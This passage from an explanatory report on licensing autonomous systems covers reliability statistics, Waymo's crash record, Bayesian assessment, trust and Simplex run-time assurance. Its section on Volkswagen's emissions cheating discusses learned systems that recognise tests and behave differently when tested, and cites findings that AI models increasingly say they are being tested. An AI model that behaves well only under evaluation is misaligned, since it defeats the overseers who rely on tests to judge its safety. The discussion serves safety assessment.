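Lohn lists approximate failure rates for each of aviation's design assurance levels, but warns that each level involves more than a tolerable failure rate. The table shows what it would take to demonstrate those rates with ten test aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

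| Level | Approximate target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100,000 years |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 years |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 5 weeks |

Direct demonstration is easy at Level D, slow but conceivable at Level C, and infeasible at Levels A and B. The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft also stops at Level C, so neither the standard nor testing alone is enough to certify systems at the two highest levels.

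*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the classic version of this argument. It first answers the objection that software can't have a failure rate because a program doesn't wear out and either has a mistake in it or does not. Inputs arrive unpredictably, so a mistake that only certain inputs trigger will show up at random times, and engineers can treat the failures like random hardware failures.

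Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

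Fixing each fault as it is found and projecting the improvement forward can still take far too long to show that a system meets the target. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. One program went from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on less than 0.1% over its first six recorded fixes. At that rate of improvement it would meet the target after 23 fixes, but by then faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues similarly accept using falling rates of takeover by safety drivers to plan a self-driving car's tests, but not to decide whether the car is safe.

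The exception is a system that receives inputs much less often than testers can run them. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet Butler and Finelli's target. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Testing could save a lot of time for software that makes one decision per patient or per flight, provided that someone can quickly tell whether each answer is right.

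Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now simulate far more operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the oracle that scores the results are trustworthy. The same doubt applies to the reweighted traffic that Liu and colleagues use at Mcity.

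### Even odds of another period as long

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. Let *λ* be the unknown failure rate per hour. The chance of no failures in *t*₀ hours is *e*^(−*λt*₀). If every value of *λ* seemed equally likely before the test, then averaging over the values that remain plausible gives the chance of surviving a further *t* hours:

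*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about even odds of running for another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of completing its next ten-hour flight, but a 1% chance of failure would be alarmingly high for an airliner. To have even odds of lasting a billion hours, the system would first have to be observed running for a billion hours without failing.

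No engineer starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that people can dispute this way of representing ignorance. But a different starting belief would have to make up a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours tested and the hours claimed. In one of their examples, an engineer wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but is willing to test for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that the engineer must more or less believe in those odds before it begins.

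Littlewood and Strigini's data on debugging show a similar pattern to Butler and Finelli's. As engineers tested one military command system, its average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they cause failures less often. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

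### Where 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer needs 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

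*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, an autonomous fleet would have to drive between 214 million and 273 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths, though people often quote it as if it would be enough. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That measurement requires about 96 deaths, so if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

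Matching human drivers' injury rate takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than matching their death rate. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car could show that it matched that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. Performance is also much easier to demonstrate for driving than for flying. At an average of 25 miles an hour, human drivers have one death in about 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times aviation's target failure rate for a single critical system.

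### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives the company's comparison with human drivers. The crash counts are approximate and are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate number for Waymo |
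|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The human figures cover everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways, so this comparison can't help California decide how much of Waymo's freeway permission to restore. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. This matters a lot because people have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

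The comparison group includes both good and bad drivers, so the record shows that replacing the present mix with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries on those streets. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to test because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo has compared its software with an attentive driver in simulated conflicts, but it says it has no equivalent crash rate because this mileage data is lacking.

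Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which could make its own cars look better by comparison. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows an 82% reduction. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night, but this seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

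Chance can't account for the reduction either. With about 180 injury crashes, random variation could move Waymo's rate up or down by roughly 15%, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar result with its own method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, although over few miles.

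IIHS could not do the same for any other company. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. An authority that licensed cars on their record would have to require both figures, because whether 50 crashes is a good result depends on how many miles the cars drove.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference. If there had been no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national human rate. One death would raise the limit to 1.7, and two would raise it to 2.3. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets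 because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles.

The serious crashes provide some indirect evidence about Waymo's death rate. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal. If about the same share of serious crashes are fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, its death rate is probably well below theirs. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

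Those reconstructions test the software on the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause. They could not reveal a kind that only a machine would cause, which can be found only by driving enough miles. Cruise's car, for example, pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

This record also could not have justified Waymo's first licence, because the company needed permission to drive the miles. Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before putting cars on sale, and their answer still holds. Waymo itself uses the record as a check after release, and relies on a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

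### When the trials aren't alike

All of these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an email in which Lorenzo Strigini makes this point about the 275-million-mile estimate, though he agrees with its conclusion. In practice, both the system and its use soon change.

Suppose a car has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and 5 on wet ones. If 5% of its test miles are wet, its overall rate will be about 0.7. If it then moves to a city where 30% of the miles are wet, the rate will rise to about 1.9, although the car has not changed and the original measurement was correct. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers could not test software in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was.

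Trials may also be less independent than they look. If 500 supervised decisions consist of ten repeat prescriptions for each of 50 patients, and the software treats each patient the same way every time, the record contains only 50 separate results, and the limit is 6% instead of 0.6%. A car's software makes many decisions a second, each in nearly the same situation as the one before, so counting decisions can greatly overstate how much a short drive has tested. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* how assessors can include doubt about independence in the calculation for a system that has not failed.

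Missing details in a record can also lead assessors to the wrong conclusions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a danger. The paper shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

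Supervision also makes performance harder to judge. When the monitor brakes and there is no crash, that doesn't prove braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the simulation they use. The same problem arises when a safety pilot takes over from an autonomous helicopter or a physician changes a prescription before the patient receives it.

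### One record, many versions

Updates weaken the record most, because they change the system it describes. Waymo's 271 million miles combine every release of its software and hardware. The company reasonably explains that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each. It also notes that recent miles make up most of the total, because the fleet has grown.

Pooling data across releases can still hide a bad one. Suppose the newest version had driven 5% of the miles and had five times the injury crash rate of the others. At about 3.4 injury crashes per million miles, it would be almost as dangerous as human drivers. Yet the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.80, and the reported reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

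Now suppose that each version drives 20 million miles before the next one replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes in that distance, so a much better or worse version would soon be obvious. But they would have only about four crashes involving serious injury or death. If a version had none, we could conclude that its rate was below 0.15 per million miles, barely an improvement on the human rate of 0.21, and we could conclude nothing useful about deaths alone.

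The strictest response is to start counting again from zero after every change. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason for this in their 1993 paper. A repair can introduce a new fault, and that fault could be worse than the one it replaced by any amount. To be as confident in the repaired program as in the old one, engineers need to be highly confident that the repair did no harm. The only way Littlewood and Strigini could see to learn that was to run the new program for a long time.

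Applied literally, this rule would discard 271 million miles of evidence after even a minor software change, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen. It would also penalise a company for fixing faults. But counting every old mile in full assumes that no update makes the system perform worse.

### Carrying evidence forward

Conservative Bayesian inference falls between those extremes. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test and revises these probabilities after seeing the results. Few people can honestly specify so much, and when failures are rare, the details they make up can determine the answer. The conservative method requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the least reassuring result.

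Zhao and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets a demanding engineering goal *ε*. Let *p* be the failure rate it must not exceed. After *n* miles without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the car is within *p* is approximately:

*θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)]

The formula describes the worst case that fits the assessor's belief. If the car meets its goal, it only just meets it, and if it doesn't, its failure rate is just above *p*, where testing is least likely to reveal the problem.

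Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundred times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who begins at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, one who begins at 10% needs 476 million, and one who begins at 95% needs none.

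In the last case, the reduction in required testing comes entirely from the initial belief, so the method is risky unless that belief has evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out how many similar systems that went through similar checks proved as safe as their makers intended. A human pilot's licence relies on the same kind of knowledge, since forty hours of flying are as weak statistical evidence of safety for a person as for a machine.

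To assess a new version, the assessor needs a different belief, about how likely it is to be no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show how strongly this belief affects the estimated failure rate. Suppose an old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the conservative estimate of its failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 1% of doubt, because the assessor cannot rule out a replacement that fails every time. A few tests would expose a system that bad, so even brief testing of a new version can be very valuable.

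Littlewood and colleagues found that treating a better system as if it were only as good as its predecessor can produce optimistic results, even though it may seem cautious. As a made-up example, suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 10%. Engineers then make an improvement that leaves the first rate unchanged and reduces the second to 1%. The new system passes 100 tests.

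An assessor who uses the old probabilities will reason that a system with a 10% failure rate would almost certainly have failed at least once in 100 tests, and will expect a rate of about 0.1%. But a system with a 1% failure rate passes all 100 tests more than a third of the time, and allowing for that raises the expected rate to about 0.36%. The improvement has made the system safer, but it has also made the remaining weakness harder to detect.

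The same approach can cover a change of conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical car that has driven through a winter and will next drive through a summer in the same city. Weather and traffic data suggest that difficult situations will fall from 14% of the total to 9%, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for about as much as 120 in summer. More winter evidence helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

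Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the software fixed and left updates for later work. An assessor can at least consult weather records, but nobody has an equally good measure of how far a retrained network differs from the previous version, so for an update the 90% might be little more than a guess.

Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues, called "confidence bootstrapping", that is directly relevant to staged permission. It calculates how confident an assessor can be that a fleet will operate without failure for a limited period ahead. The fleet starts small, which limits the risk while confidence is low, and can grow as safe operation raises that confidence. An authority using this method would have to justify only the next step, rather than the system's whole life at once.

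### What process evidence can add

Neither testing nor an operating record can show, before a system enters service, that it will fail no more than once in a billion hours. Aviation relies on process evidence instead, and there is a good argument for doing so. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 2011 article that careful specification, review and proof are evidence that the program might contain no faults at all, rather than evidence of a low failure rate.

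This kind of claim has the advantage of not weakening with use. If engineers can be 99% confident that a program has no dangerous design fault, the chance that such a fault will ever cause a disaster is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies. That is a stronger guarantee than the target of one failure in a billion hours, because a program that only just met that target would have about a 10% chance of causing a disaster during the life of the 1,000-aircraft fleet.

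The argument suits a short program with a precise specification. It can't apply to a neural network that misreads one runway image in 10,000, because the engineers already know the network isn't perfect. They can only hope that its errors are rare and that the rest of the aircraft can handle them. Evidence about how they trained it may still suggest that its failure rate is low, but process evidence is weakest for that kind of claim.

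Even for conventional software, 99% confidence needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers a development method that has succeeded on every one of *n* previous projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's reliability, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight justify 90% confidence, and reaching 99% takes 98. A project counts as a success only if its product achieved the extreme reliability required of it, which nobody can know until the product has been in service for a very long time. The calculation also assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful for the first aircraft steered by a neural network.

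Littlewood and Strigini found that the industry had done little to improve on this by 2011. Engineers had gained two more decades of experience without recording how well their methods worked. For instance, nobody was tracking how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, still disagreed about what following its recommended practices showed about a product's reliability.

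Lohn quotes a warning in DO-178C that engineers can't quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because the available methods did not inspire confidence. A regulator who rejects 500 clean trials as too few, but accepts review records that nobody has ever linked to a failure rate, is not clearly applying the stricter test.

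Littlewood and Strigini don't accept the conclusion of some engineers that authorities should stop assigning probabilities to design faults, or the argument that the present system should be left alone because a one-in-a-billion failure probability is impossible to prove. Numbers are needed to determine whether one set of practices leads to fewer accidents than another, because that is a question about frequencies.

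They suggest that an authority could instead set a less demanding requirement for a new system, at least at first, and openly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk. A system with 3 million failure-free hours could then be licensed for work where one failure in a million hours is tolerable. The authority would not have to pretend that more process documentation had closed a thousandfold gap between the demonstrated performance and a stricter requirement.

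## What it means to trust a licensed system

An authority that licenses a system after 3 million failure-free hours has evidence about those hours. The licence then lets the system operate for many more hours, some in conditions that no one tested, and in those conditions the authority has to trust the system. Whether the authority should trust it depends on what trust is, and people often confuse trust with statistical confidence or public approval.

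### Trust and its neighbours

Much research on automation follows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues use this definition for autonomous spacecraft in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) recounts an older definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions.

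Both definitions describe a state of mind. For licensing, what an authority permits matters more than how it feels, so it is more useful to define trust as reliance beyond what anyone has verified. Suppose testers have flown a drone 1,000 times in light wind over flat ground. Licensing it for those conditions takes a little trust, because tomorrow's flight will differ slightly from the tests. Licensing it to fly over a city in storms would take much more.

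Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Hobbs and colleagues define it as the system's real competency, given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. An autopilot can therefore be trustworthy as an adviser to two pilots but not as their replacement. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the aim of human-factors research is appropriate reliance, not more trust.

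People's trust in a system can change while the system stays the same. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. One pilot in a study they cite thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off. Too little trust leaves a good system underused, and too much leads people to use one where it is unsuitable.

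A person can trust a system the right amount by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026) explain in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A passenger who trusts an excellent robotaxi because of its pleasant voice would also trust a dangerous one with the same voice.

Statistical confidence also differs from trust. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, use "confidence" to mean a confidence interval and explicitly exclude the strength of anyone's belief. A limit on the failure rate calculated from 1,000 trials without failure holds only for work like those trials, so anyone who applies it to next year's work is trusting that the work will be similar.

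Public acceptance means that people will tolerate or use a system. Henry Liu was describing acceptance when he told Fortune (2024) that driving tests would help developers "face less resistance from the cities". Good safety figures may not be enough to win it. Koopman and Widen argue that self-driving cars must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving negligently. A fleet that halved road deaths but killed more pedestrians would meet justified resistance. People can also accept an unsafe system, so their acceptance gives a licensing authority poor evidence of safety.

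### The step beyond the tests

No test programme covers every situation, and a useful licence permits work in situations that the tests left out. The authority must therefore infer from the test results how the system will behave in those situations. Licensing requires trust because the authority relies on this inference before anyone has checked it.

If an authority tried to avoid this by licensing only the situations it had tested, the licence would permit almost nothing, because no two left turns are identical down to the position of every pedestrian. It would also defeat the purpose of the machine. London and Danks observe in *Regulating Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems are, almost by definition, meant for situations whose context nobody can specify in advance.

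Process-based certification also requires an inference about future flights, but that inference starts from specifications and reviews instead of test results.

Koopman and Wagner argue that only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about the safety of self-driving cars, but that this uncertainty is a reason not to deploy them. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops, reaches the same conclusion about autonomous systems in general and suggests that regulators may have to take calculated risks.

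Rare events make the circle hard to break. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who simulates 10 billion miles using 100 million miles of recorded driving, then checks the simulator with 10 million miles of road tests. If there were 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, each happening once in 100 million miles, the recordings would probably miss about 370 of them. Although each kind is rare, a car would meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles.

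If one in a hundred of those encounters killed someone, they would cause a death every 27 million miles, about three times the rate for human drivers. The road tests would include about 37 such encounters, with a 69% chance that none was fatal, so the developer could truthfully report no deaths for a car much more dangerous than a human driver.

Sometimes what is missing is a correct answer to test against, rather than a probability. Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, in which people can list the possible states and outcomes, from "large-world" problems, in which they cannot. They argue that measuring whether trust is at the right level requires an oracle that can judge correctness, and that most large-world decisions have none. They study people who take advice from AI, but the point applies to licensing too. Testers can easily score whether a car stops at a red light, but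 it is much harder to specify what the car should do at a flooded junction where a bystander is waving cars through.

### What the inference can rest on

The simplest reason to trust a system in untested conditions is that they resemble the tested ones, and engineers can increase the resemblance by making tests more like real work. Hobbs and colleagues describe letting software choose actions without carrying them out, so that operators can check its choices safely. NASA did this with AEGIS, which plans scientific observations, before letting it carry them out. Two spacecraft can also practise close manoeuvres while 50 kilometres apart if their software receives data that shows them one kilometre apart.

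Deciding which similarities matter is difficult. To a Marine, a runway marked with sandbags was an ordinary landing site, but the Navy's autonomous helicopter treated the sandbags as an obstruction. People judge similarity by what matters to them, and a machine may respond to other features.

A long record helps because it includes situations nobody thought to test. But a crash record grows slowly, so Koopman and Wagner want developers to investigate near misses as well. If near misses are much more common than crashes, engineers can find and correct many of the causes before anyone is hurt. This works only if the near misses have the same causes as the crashes. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian underneath it may have no near misses of that kind on record.

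People who understand how a system works can predict its behavior far beyond the conditions they tested. Engineers who know how a metal bends can load a wing in a few ways and calculate how it will respond to many other loads. Nobody has equivalent equations for a pilot, but examiners have long experience of people. Koopman and Wagner give this experience as one reason a short driving test is enough for humans, along with the minimum age, supervised instruction and compulsory insurance.

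Trust in a licensed system might also rest on someone having to pay when it fails, as an insurer does. This gives a company a reason to find out how its machine will behave and protects victims if the authority's inference is wrong, though it is not itself evidence of the machine's behavior. Topcu and colleagues ask whether waiving a manufacturer's liability would reduce the pressure to build safe vehicles. An insurer's willingness to cover a system at a low price might be modest evidence of safety, because the insurer loses money if it has misjudged the risk.

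Even the threat of severe penalties does not guarantee honesty, however. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, recounts that after Cruise did not mention in its crash report that its car had dragged the pedestrian, it lost its permit and its chief executive, and General Motors eventually shut it down.

Cruise's case also shows that an authority has to trust the company as well as the car. Hobbs and colleagues cite Mayer's three grounds for trusting a person: ability, benevolence and integrity. A test can measure a car's ability, but benevolence and integrity mostly concern the people who build the car, run it and report what it did.

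### Behaviour or reasons?

Mark Roboff and David Tate differ on what should support the inference. Roboff's check-ride argument is that good training and observed performance can be enough to "assign trust" to a network nobody can read. Tate wants testers to measure the system's "thinking" too, because a system that consistently acts for the right reasons should also be dependable in situations they have not tried.

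A system that passes by relying on an accidental cue is a hard case for both approaches. Suppose a car tested with Mcity's dummy child has learned to brake for the robotic platform under the dummy while ignoring the dummy itself. It passes 200 runs out of 200, so testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1.5% of the time. That estimate is correct when the platform is present, but it doesn't apply to children on real streets, who have no platform under them.

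Roboff could fairly reply that these tests were unrepresentative, but someone has to notice that the platform affects the results. An examiner used to human drivers probably wouldn't notice, because no human driver would brake for the platform and overlook the child.

Tate's method could fail here too, if testers recorded only what passed between the car's modules. The log would show that the car detected an object, classified it as a pedestrian, planned a stop and braked. Each step would look right, because the mistake is inside the classifier, which labels platforms as pedestrians. Testers would have to find out which part of the image produced the label, which can be difficult in a large network.

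The imaginary car might well report that it had braked for a child, but that explanation is another output of its software, and someone has to test whether it matches what actually caused the braking. The World Economic Forum's *Physical AI* describes vehicles that can tell a passenger why they slowed down, but its conclusion that AI is "no longer a black box" is too strong.

Testers could expose the fault by sending out the platform without the dummy, then suspending the dummy from a wire without the platform. The car would brake for the platform and hit the dummy. Both runs measure only behaviour, but together they show why the car passed the earlier tests. Roboff is therefore right that testers can learn a great deal without reading the network, provided they vary one thing at a time rather than repeat the examination. Inspecting the network is still useful because it can suggest what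 to vary.

The reasons for a system's behaviour matter more the further its licence extends beyond the tests. A warehouse robot might navigate by a stripe on the floor, although its designers meant it to recognise the shelves. If the stripe is always there, an authority could reasonably license the robot for that warehouse on performance alone. Tate's requirement becomes much more important when the licence covers other warehouses, because the robot's record doesn't show how it will behave without a stripe.

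### Volkswagen's two settings

The imaginary car passed by accident, whereas Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had written software to recognise when a car was being tested. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In the official US emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

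Repeating the test could not have exposed the cheating. Suppose an honest car passes with probability *h* and a cheating car with probability *c*. After *n* passes, the odds that a car is honest are (*h*/*c*)ⁿ times what they were before. If both kinds of car always pass, *h*/*c* is 1, and even a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. The laboratory took accurate measurements, but of a setting that drivers seldom used.

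Process evidence also failed. US rules required manufacturers to disclose software that reduced the emissions controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen did not. Because the switch was in ordinary code, Tate's approach would have done better if an independent tester had recorded why the software chose each setting, but not if the regulator had relied on Volkswagen's own records.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models emitted many times the legal limit. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted the truth only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

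A learned system could acquire a similar switch without any engineer intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour only in conditions that resembled a test. Nobody could then find the switch by reading the code or questioning the staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that newer AI models more often output statements that they are being tested. A system that can recognise a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but there is less reason to assume that its behaviour in the test will continue afterwards.

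Disguised tests can help, but how much depends on how often the system misbehaves. Suppose a system recognises 95% of disguised tests and misbehaves whenever it does not recognise one. Sixty tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it misbehaves on only one in 1,000 ordinary drives, and at the same rate on tests it does not recognise, the same chance would take about 60,000 tests. The spacecraft exercise is also realistic only if the software does not detect that the distances are false. Authorities therefore also need measurements from ordinary service, preferably collected by someone other than the company.

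### Familiar exams and unfamiliar drivers

Pfotenhauer and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that familiar licensing routines may build trust better than technical checklists. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understands a system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, even if it is perfectly safe. Few people could judge whether a car's developers had met 70 software objectives, but almost anyone can ask whether the car has been examined in snow, how often it failed, and who can take its licence away.

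A licence can also make trust more specific. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports Lee and See's view that people use automation better when their trust depends on the context. A passenger who knows that a car is licensed for dry city streets has reason to be wary of it on an icy mountain road. The passenger could not learn this from a general statement that the car complies with a standard.

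The objection to licensing is that a familiar ritual can make people trust a system more without making it safer. Hobbs and colleagues put trust and readiness on separate axes, and describe high trust in an unready system as over-confidence.

A German scheme shows how this could happen. For the 2025 IAA Mobility motor show in Munich, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and its partners offered companies an "Autonomous Driver Licence". According to TUM's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025), the inspection company DEKRA would test each vehicle in advance, and the organisers would present the licence at a press event before a week of public rides. The licence gave no legal permission, and vehicles already needed approval to drive on the road with a safety driver.

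The organisers openly called the licence symbolic, and DEKRA's tests were a real check. But TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* promotes the scheme as a demonstration of safety in "real, unpredictable traffic situations" while offering applicants a data set covering the entire test track. The scheme was also open to Level 2 systems, which a person must supervise at all times. A driver-assistance system could therefore earn an "Autonomous Driver Licence", and a customer who heard that name might stop watching the road.

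Because the human driving test is familiar, people may also trust it for machines without noticing that their trust depends on what they know about human drivers.

A pass deserves more trust the more often bad systems fail. Suppose half of all applicants are as bad as Autoware, which has a 94% chance of completing a 20-mile road test without a crash, and the other half never crash. If examiners looked only for crashes, a pass would raise the chance that a car was good from 50% to about 52%. An examination that good cars always passed and bad cars failed nine times in ten would raise it to 91%, though the public might find the two examinations equally reassuring.

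Researchers could test Pfotenhauer and colleagues' suggestion by showing people good and bad systems that had been through a licensing routine and measuring their trust in each. If trust rose equally for both, the routine would be working as advertising. It would be more valuable if it led people to trust the good systems more and the bad ones less, which is more likely if they can see the failures. Hobbs and colleagues reserve their highest level of trust readiness for systems that the whole community of operators accepts and understands, including in conditions known to cause errors.

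## Certified limits and changes approved in advance

A licensing authority has to trust a system in situations that nobody tested. Engineers can reduce how much depends on that trust through run-time assurance, in which certified equipment keeps the system within safe limits whatever commands the system issues. A regulator can also approve changes in advance by specifying which changes the manufacturer may make and which tests each new version must pass. Both methods keep process-based certification for the parts it suits and allow a learned or adaptive component.

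### A simple controller guarding a complex one

The best-known design for run-time assurance is Simplex, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast program but let it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. A short verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program gets it wrong or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the answer is always right even if nobody understands the fast program.

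With a machine in motion, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's rule is therefore to reject any command that might make the system unstable and give the rest the benefit of the doubt. The design works like this:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A certified monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after that command.
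3. If it could, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the certified fallback, a simpler controller that may perform worse but stays within the limits.
5. Once the machine is well clear of the limit, the untrusted controller can take over again.

The second step matters most because a monitor that reacts only when the machine has reached a limit leaves the fallback too little time and space to work.

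Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

### When a drone has to turn

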